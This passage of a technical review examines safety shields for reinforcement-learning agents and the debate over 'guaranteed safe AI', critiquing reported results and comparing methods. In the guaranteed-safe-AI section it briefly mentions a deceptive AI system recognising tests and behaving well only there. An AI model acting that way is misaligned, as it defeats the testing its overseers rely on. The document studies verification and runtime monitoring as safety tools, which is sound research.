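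Carr and colleagues prove that this combined shield keeps the agent out of bad states if the submodels together cover every state and include every starting state. They do not prove that the agent reaches the goal. To direct it there, they give each submodel without a goal state a local target, which is to move to a neighboring submodel that leads towards the goal.

These are the results for the larger problems, with a limit of 100,000 seconds. The first number in each name is the width of the grid.

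| Problem | States | Whole model | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | out of time | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | out of time | 860 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | out of time | 1,609 s |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | out of time | 4,601 s |

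The method clearly helps, but Carr and colleagues' numbers do not support the claim in their abstract that it keeps agents safe in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other model-based approaches can handle. The largest model solved in parts has 5.1 times as many states as the largest one solved whole in Intercept, 3.8 times as many in Refuel, and 1.6 times as many in Obstacle. They also solved a 16-by-16 version of Evade in parts, which took 9,601 seconds, but they give no state count for the whole model because the computation timed out. If the count grows with the fourth power of the width, as the number of pairs of positions does, this version has about 16 times as many states as the eight-by-eight one.

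Computing the shield in parts was over a hundred times faster than computing it whole in only one case, Refuel(16,18), where it took 860 seconds instead of more than 100,000. Where both methods finished, computing in parts was at most 11 times faster, and it was slower on the smallest Obstacle grid.

In the learning experiments, agents with local shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both reached 95% after training. The unshielded baseline of 3,153 and 1,023 violations is identical to the one in the AAAI paper. Carr and colleagues probably reused the old figures, since that paper averaged over six domains and this one uses four.

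Splitting the model may also leave the agent with no action that all the local shields allow. Suppose that a slip can leave the agent in either of two cells that look the same, p in one part of the grid and q in another. The only safe action in p is to go left, and the only safe action in q is to go right. A shield for the whole model would block the move that leads to the support {p, q}, since no action is safe from both cells. The local shields allow it because p and q count as exits from the part the agent is leaving, and the shields for the other two parts each account for only one of the cells. After the move, one local shield allows only "left" and the other only "right", so the agent has no allowed action.

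The theorem still holds trivially in this case, because an agent with no allowed actions cannot take an unsafe one. But a real robot has to do something, and even standing still may be unsafe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls such states "stuck" and notes that shields can lead to them even when the agent sees everything. Carr and colleagues give no rule for what a stuck agent should do, and they do not report how often agents got stuck. The 95% success rate suggests that this was rare in their grids, which they had divided by hand along natural lines.

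## Other safe reinforcement learning and the debate on provable AI safety

All of Carr's guarantees depend on a model that somebody has to write down first. Most other work on safe reinforcement learning assumes less and promises less in return. Könighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, sort the field into three categories: changing the reward, adding a constraint on cost, and blocking unsafe actions. (Carr's co-authors Jansen and Junges helped write the review, so it is an insider's account of shields.)

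### Penalties and constraints

The easiest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching its goal. A shortcut past a pit succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in the pit, while a detour always succeeds but reduces the reward by 300 because it takes extra steps. With a penalty P for falling in, the shortcut is worth 900 − 0.1P on average and the detour is worth 700, so the detour is better only if P is above 2,000. If the robot fell in only once in a thousand attempts, P would have to be above 299,000. The designer therefore needs to know the risk to set the penalty, and the robot learns nothing from even a well-chosen penalty until it has fallen in.

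Constrained learning keeps reward and cost apart. The agent looks for a policy that solves

maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, γ is a discount factor and d is a fixed budget. Carr's shields instead require that

P(the agent ever enters a bad state) = 0

If entering a bad state costs 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of failure. A budget of 0.01 then permits one failure in a hundred runs. If costs can add up within a run, the expected cost no longer determines how often runs fail. A robot that collides ten times in one run out of a thousand also has an expected cost of 0.01.

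On paper, setting d to zero would give the same requirement as the shield, but without a model, the learner has to estimate the cost from its own runs. Even 5,000 runs of a fixed policy without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a violation is below about 0.0006 per run. The learner also has to try worse policies before it reaches that one. Sheng and colleagues make a similar point about planning algorithms with cost constraints, which bound the expected cost but cannot completely prevent violations. Constrained learning has the big advantage of needing only a signal when something costly happens.

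An agent can also build a shield from its own accidents. In 2022, Shperberg, Liu and Stone proposed recording each state and action that led to a catastrophe, then forbidding that action in that state. This method also needs no model, but it does not prevent the first accident of each kind, and a large environment has many kinds.

### Verifying the network directly

Another option is to train a network by any method and then use a constraint solver to prove something about it. The software translates the network's arithmetic into constraints and searches for an input, within a given range, that produces a forbidden output. If the solver shows that no such input exists, this proves that the network never produces a forbidden output within that range. This is difficult because a common type of artificial neuron outputs either zero or its input, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ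 cases.

Recurrent networks are even harder to verify because they have memory. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a workaround called unrolling, which fixes the length of the input sequence and copies the network once for each step. This produces a network without memory, but checking the agent's behavior on all possible sequences of that length is intractable.

Such a proof is also limited in scope. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a model of the world, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause. A solver might prove that a robot's network never chooses "right" when the camera shows a pit, but whether the robot ends up in the pit also depends on how slippery the floor is. Carr's extraction method avoids both problems by checking a small controller together with a model of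 the environment, but the resulting certificate doesn't cover the original network.

### Shields with and without full observation

Alshiekh and colleagues, including Carr's co-author Topcu, brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018 for agents that can see the full state. The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It first marks all unsafe states. Then it marks every state where the environment can respond to each of the agent's actions with a move to a marked state, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. The unmarked states form the winning region. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the game. Carr's shields apply the same idea to sets of states, which are far more numerous than individual states.

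Shields of this kind treat a one-in-a-million risk the same as a certain one. Könighofer and colleagues also describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a limit ε. In their demonstration, a drone delivers a package between buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With h = 20 and ε = 0, the drone learned to fly round a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and received more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

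The limit applies separately at each step, so the total risk can exceed it. Suppose a risky action causes disaster with probability 0.1, and the limit is also 0.1. The shield allows the action the first time because the agent could act safely from then on. If the agent survives, the shield allows the action again for the same reason. An agent that takes the risk four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. A shield that kept track of past risks would prevent this, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

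Their list of advantages largely matches Carr's experiments: no violations if the model is correct, often faster learning, and no interference when the agent chooses safe actions. Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield does not change over time. But a restrictive shield can keep the agent from exploring states it could learn from, and computing a shield for a realistic environment may take too long. The model can at least leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for fully observable environments with billions of states.

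Shields also work for agents that plan instead of learning. The planner in Sheng and colleagues' 2023 study simulates thousands of possible futures before each move. Without a shield, it entered unsafe states an average of 0.5 to 192.1 times per run, depending on the problem. With a shield, it entered none in ten runs of each problem.

The effect of shielding on performance varied widely. In a refueling problem with 1,081 states, the best shielded planner raised the average return from −199 to 934. In the largest problem, a version of RockSample with 1.2 million states, the return fell from 1,008 to 540. The software could not compute a shield for the whole model within an hour, so the planner used one built from parts. When the planner applied the shield only to its next move, and not in its simulated futures, the return on this problem was −119.

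| Method | What it guarantees | During learning? | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | nothing | no | a penalty of the right size |
| Constrained learning | expected cost within a budget, as estimated from samples | usually not | a cost signal |
| Shield learned from accidents | no repeat of a recorded mistake | yes | a signal that marks catastrophes |
| Direct network verification | correct outputs for a range of inputs | no | a trained network |
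| Shield with full observation | no bad states | yes | all possible transitions |
| Probabilistic shield | a way to keep the risk low after each action | yes | transition probabilities |
| Shielded planning | no bad states, if the sampled belief misses no relevant state | no learning phase | a POMDP and a simulator |
| Carr's extracted controller | a computed probability of success | no | a POMDP with exact probabilities |
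| Carr's shield | no bad states | yes | a partial model |

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this style of guarantee to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in such systems. Testers can miss failures, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well only there. So they ask for three components:

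- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or gives a quantitative bound on the risk that it doesn't

Carr's methods have all three components. The POMDP is the world model, and the temporal-logic formula or reach-avoid requirement is the specification. PRISM or Storm verifies an extracted controller, while a satisfiability solver verifies a shield in advance. Sanjit Seshia, a core author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, worked with Junges and Jansen to develop the algorithm behind Carr's shields.

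Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Carr's specifications fit level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written requirements for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. His model checking fits level 9 of 10, which covers sound bounds on the probability of failure. His world models are harder to place, but experts can read and audit all of a grid world, which suggests level 3 of 5. Level 4 requires a proof that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics, which a grid with made-up slip probabilities lacks.

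They also mention an alternative, similar to Carr's extraction, of turning a black-box system into an interpretable policy and proving its safety directly, without a separate world model. They suspect this may be harder, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. In Carr's experiments, the policies were arguably simpler than the models, since the controllers needed only a handful of memory nodes while the models had up to millions of states. But a short program can generate all of those states, so the comparison depends on whether one counts the states or the length of the program.

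### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection is that proving something about a model does not prove it about the real world. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes a critic's example, the Perseverance rover. Formal verification guaranteed that the onboard software would run correctly, but nobody proved that the rover would land on Mars, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

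In Carr's own field, the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the problem. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a model of a car crossing a small city with traffic lights, one pedestrian and no other cars. With a three-by-three grid of intersections, the model has between 2,916 and 26,244 states, depending on the task, and computing a policy took between 51 and 475 seconds. With a four-by-four grid, it has 243 times as many states, and the computation timed out.

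The dangers that worry Dalrymple and colleagues most are far harder to model. They propose, for example, a system that verifies whether a DNA sequence is too dangerous to manufacture. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given feedback on the original paper, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that this was like asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

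Writing the specification is hard too, even for everyday tasks. Singapore's official driving handbooks tell drivers to leave a one-meter gap when passing a parked vehicle and forbid them to cross a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car behind a badly parked vehicle may have to break one of these rules. A requirement such as "do no harm" would be much harder to specify than either rule.

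The first of Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over a hundred steps but only 37% over a thousand. However, somebody still has to estimate ε, and there may be no data for doing so in a new situation.

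They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that an accurate world model is possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because a verifier has to cover every plan using a model that people can trust, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can find it with a model that nobody else understands.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. That is fair, and it helps anyone who has to audit the system, but the assumptions may still be false.

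Ammann adds that the model need not be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*. Carr's shields rely on the same principle when a partial model contains extra transitions. Agustin Martinez Suñe, replying to a critic, also stressed that the approach does not depend on a 0% failure rate.

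This is the main point of disagreement, because a model can be so conservative that it is useless. In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic dismissed as "risible" the claim that informative models of this kind are feasible. Ammann was also challenged there to sketch one for human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people by a set of possible behaviors and checking the specification against all of them. This works for an obstacle that moves one cell at a time. But if the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, the verifier may have to reject every message.

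Scarbro and Mangal found that Carr's shields may be too conservative when perception is imperfect, which partly supports the critics. But their error estimates and Lexpop's families of models offer ways to make inexact models useful, although people still have to decide which states and errors are possible.

Ammann also suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if the observations no longer fit the model. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that the main controller is safe forever. Such a backup could also help agents that get stuck under Carr's compositional shields. The critic who rejected the models liked runtime monitoring, but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems wrong, because the guarantee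 holds only if the model fits the real system, and the monitor checks for signs that it doesn't.

Both sides expect AI to help with formal verification, though they disagree about how much. AI has become far better at proving theorems since 2024, so the verifier now looks like the easiest of the three components. But a proof about a model doesn't show that the model matches the world. Perfectly reliable reasoners also have theoretical limits. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) defines an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim but may leave a question unanswered. Under its strict definitions, a system that is accurate and trusted cannot also match human reasoning on every problem. This doesn't rule out a proof about a particular robot, but it suggests that a verifier that is never wrong will sometimes fail to reach an answer.

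Narrower guarantees are less controversial. Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly in favor of using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Some rules for AI agents could also be enforced without a model of the world. For example, an assistant based on a language model might be forbidden to send an email until its user approves. In Carr's notation this rule is ¬Send U Approve, and a program with two states can enforce it by blocking the "send" command until approval. Such a filter would be a very simple shield. It could not check whether the email is misleading or whether the user has read it. Carr's own experiments do not involve language models.

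### Carr's view of certification

Carr does not appear to have taken a public position on guaranteed safe AI, so this section bases its parallels on the structure of the methods. The closest he has come is a paper with Bakirtzis and colleagues, *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), on how regulators should approve autonomous systems. They write that "it is impossible to make autonomous systems 100% safe 100% of the time" and acknowledge that formal methods give no guidance on how to translate human values into a specification. In their view, many failures come from systems that work properly but pursue a different idea of success from their users'. They count the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, among these failures.

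They propose that regulators approve a system for particular uses in particular settings and revise the approval as evidence comes in, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs. Engineers would start with a formal model, test the system under close supervision and correct the model where it doesn't match what they observe. This proposal is much closer to Ammann's position than to the idea that a single proof settles whether a system is safe.

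Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot whenever it loses its connection, but never on a delivery robot. The probabilities of losing and regaining the connection, p₁ and p₂, are unknown at first. If the designers assume that the two are equal, Storm calculates that the drone can succeed at least about 93% of the time, whatever that shared value is. Should field tests then show that they differ, the designers would recompute the result for both parameters and might permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. In a city with safe landing places on roofs, they could instead choose a policy that succeeds for any values of p₁ and p₂, although the drone might wait on a roof for a very long time.
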